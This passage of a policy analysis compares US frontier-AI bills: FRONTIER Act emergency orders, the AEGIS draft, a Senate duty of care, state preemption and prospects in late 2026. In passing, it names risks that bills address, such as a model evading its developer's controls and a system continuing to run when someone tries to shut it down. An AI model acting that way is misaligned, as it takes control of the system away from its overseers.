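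The Secretary may renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but must lift it once the risk is no longer imminent. If the Secretary misses the June 22 deadline, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another unless the facts are materially different. A developer can speed up the process by applying at once. If it applies on May 9, the Secretary must decide by June 8, and the provisional order ends by June 15 unless a final order replaces it.

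If the developer ignored the order and kept the model online for ten days after May 8, it could owe $10 million a day, or $100 million in total. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also face up to ten years in prison.

The developer in this example waits 43 days before a court can consider whether the order was justified. Before a final order, the bill lets courts hear only constitutional challenges to section 8 or to the Secretary's powers under the Act. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any judge reviewed the evidence. Anthropic would have learned more about the government's reasons and what would end the suspension, but the public might not have, since the Secretary only has to publish final orders. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week would shorten the wait and still let the government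 act within hours, which supporters of the bill can give as the reason for the long wait.

### Whether the harm has to be near

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a very large harm, so on a literal reading only the risk must be present or impending, and the harm could be years away. Almost any model with a catastrophic risk would then qualify on the day of its release, and the word "imminent" would add very little to the definition.

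A developer would have good arguments for a narrower reading. "Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, and the section is headed "Emergency orders". The bill also requires verifiers to refer a model to the Secretary only if it fails the benefit test in a way that poses an imminent risk, so the drafters evidently thought some models would fail the test without creating an emergency.

The choice between the narrow and literal readings matters most for biological weapons and open weights. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that could guide a biology graduate through the eight months of work needed to make a dangerous pathogen. On the narrow reading, the Secretary might have to wait until someone was close to finishing. By then thousands of people would have the weights, and an order to the developer would achieve little. On the literal reading, the Secretary could act before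 publication, but could also suspend a model whose benefits far exceeded its risk, because section 8 doesn't mention benefits. Congress could avoid both results by letting the Secretary act when waiting would remove the last good chance to prevent the harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids this question. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its shutdown power would apply when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This trigger is clearer, but the first catastrophe may already have happened by the time the government can act. The bill would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

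### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. No other law would authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to the section.

The clause would make it harder for officials to improvise, because they would have to use a single route with written reasons and fixed deadlines. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, for example, rested on what Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of export control laws.

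But the clause might not have covered the June order. It applies only if an official acts wholly or in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the stated reason for the June order was possible use by foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could cite the same concern under the same export law and avoid section 8. The developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The developer could sue immediately, though, which it could not do over a provisional order.

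Reading "imminent" literally also gives the Secretary of Commerce more power and every other official less, because more actions would count as responses to an imminent risk. If the Secretary wrongly declined to act, no other part of the federal government could stop the model on that ground.

### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers an alternative draft bill called the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises that report. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

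To get the order, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, the same court that reviews final orders under the FRONTIER Act. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess developers and their models. They would have to report an imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of finding it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

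If the department has to go to court first, a judge outside both the company and the department reviews the evidence before customers lose the model. This could prevent a mistaken suspension from taking a useful model away from its users, but the delay could also mean that a suspension comes after a catastrophe. Judges can act quickly in emergencies, but the department would first have to assemble a case, and much of the evidence would belong to the developer.

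Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The differences support his judgement. The department would have to win in court before it could stop a model, and the reported list of dangers leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the government could stop its models, and the June order against it had not needed a judge's approval. Its preference for a judge may still be right, but legislators would have reason to examine the details closely. At a hearing two weeks earlier, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had rejected the general idea of AI companies helping to write the rules: "No to them writing the regulations." MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for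 Hacking* reports that he prefers liability. His bill with Senator Chris Murphy would punish developers that have reason to know what their agents can do but fail to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking.

### The duty of care discussed in the Senate

The duty proposed in the Senate talks was the closest to SB 1047's, which would have required reasonable care. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democratic negotiator, discussed requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), under the proposal the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer for proof of compliance and send government auditors to test its products. As of September, the senators had not decided how the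 government could block a model, but they were considering a role for the federal courts.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to a deal in July, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Involving the courts may have been an attempt to meet that objection.

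The proposal would make developers show that they are being careful, which suits an industry where they hold most of the evidence. But Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, could not establish what would count as reasonable, so the complaint that SB 1047 was vague would apply at least as strongly here. A duty of care could also fail to cover the case that SB 1047's ban was meant to address, where a developer has been careful but its model is still too dangerous to release. The government would then need the separate power to block a release, and the senators had not agreed on the standard for using it.

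| | FRONTIER Act: verifiers | FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | AEGIS draft | Senate duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed harm | Reasonable precautions against harm |
| Who decides | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The Secretary of Commerce, with limited court review later | A federal judge | Commerce would check compliance; courts might decide on blocking |
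| Who has to prove the case | Nobody; the verifier forms its own opinion | The Secretary, at a hearing in the department | The Commerce Department | The developer, when asked about its precautions; unsettled for blocking |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Apparently covered | Unsettled |
| Can it stop a model? | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the courts |

### Whether a state ban would survive

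If New York passed its original ban again in 2028, the FRONTIER Act would probably not override the central rule that a developer "shall not deploy" a model posing an unreasonable risk. The bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. New York's rule falls into none of these areas because it doesn't require the developer to disclose, audit or report anything. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the override as limited to the functions that the federal law would take over, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. All three mainly impose duties in the areas the bill covers.

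Developers would still challenge the ban. A later clause protects states' power to regulate how businesses and people use AI, as long as the state puts no substantive duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer could argue from this that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions altogether. The better answer is that the clause lists what the override leaves untouched and does not enlarge the override. The developer could also argue that a state injunction would obstruct the federal system of emergency orders, since courts sometimes set aside state laws that obstruct federal ones even without an express override. That argument is more serious, but section 8 is the exclusive route only for federal officials, and Congress chose to list the subjects it was taking from the states.

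New York would lose most of the duties that support its ban, such as those requiring developers to publish a protocol and report incidents to the state. It also could not require a state certificate or other approval before release, because the bill expressly overrides such requirements. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal verifiers' reports and the incident reports. A verifier's finding that a model's risk exceeds its benefits would be strong evidence in a case under a state ban, if the department's rules allowed the state to use it that way. In that respect, the bill might make a state ban easier to enforce than New York's original one, which did not require developers to send the state their test results.

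The other proposals would be more likely to override a state ban. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft covered what developers do before deployment, so it would be especially likely to override a ban on internal use. The Senate negotiators considered stopping states from enforcing laws on "certain risks posed by AI models", which would probably include any ban on risking critical harm. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's, but California has no ban, so it is unclear whether the draft would override one. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states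 should retain full authority to legislate", so it presumably considers its own draft strong enough to justify an override.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. State deployment bans would be much safer under that version than under the current bill. They are stricter than anything the bill now expressly requires of developers, so they would almost certainly survive.

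### The bills in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that by early September the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had only been introduced and referred to two committees. Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package including the bill. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the original four, defended it as "not perfect" but able to pass and become law. If it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

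The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan may move ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Besides the narrower override, her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

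President Trump remains the main obstacle. In September he said that existing powers were already adequate, and the Associated Press reported in December that he had encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Signing the FRONTIER Act would also limit his own administration, because a clause makes section 8 the only federal route. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and up to 11 in the Senate.

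Some newer Democratic proposals go beyond reporting. In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He then introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would set up a safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that the three senators tried to force a vote on the bill around the start of October. Requiring companies to share a model is weaker than requiring them to get approval, unless the board can also block the release.

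Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee again, has proposed something closer to approval regulation. Under her plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met the federal safeguards. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, barring the release of "superintelligence" and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It would define superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down, so a developer could not defend a release by showing that its safeguards made the risk reasonable.

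Members have not agreed on which of these ideas to pursue or whether to override state law. Overriding state law may become a more pressing question because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which makes a new state ban more likely, though the governors who stopped the first two were both Democrats. One of the new House members, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 1047. According to Crowell & Moring, his plans include independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them. The fines would give the FRONTIER Act's benefit test the penalty it now lacks.
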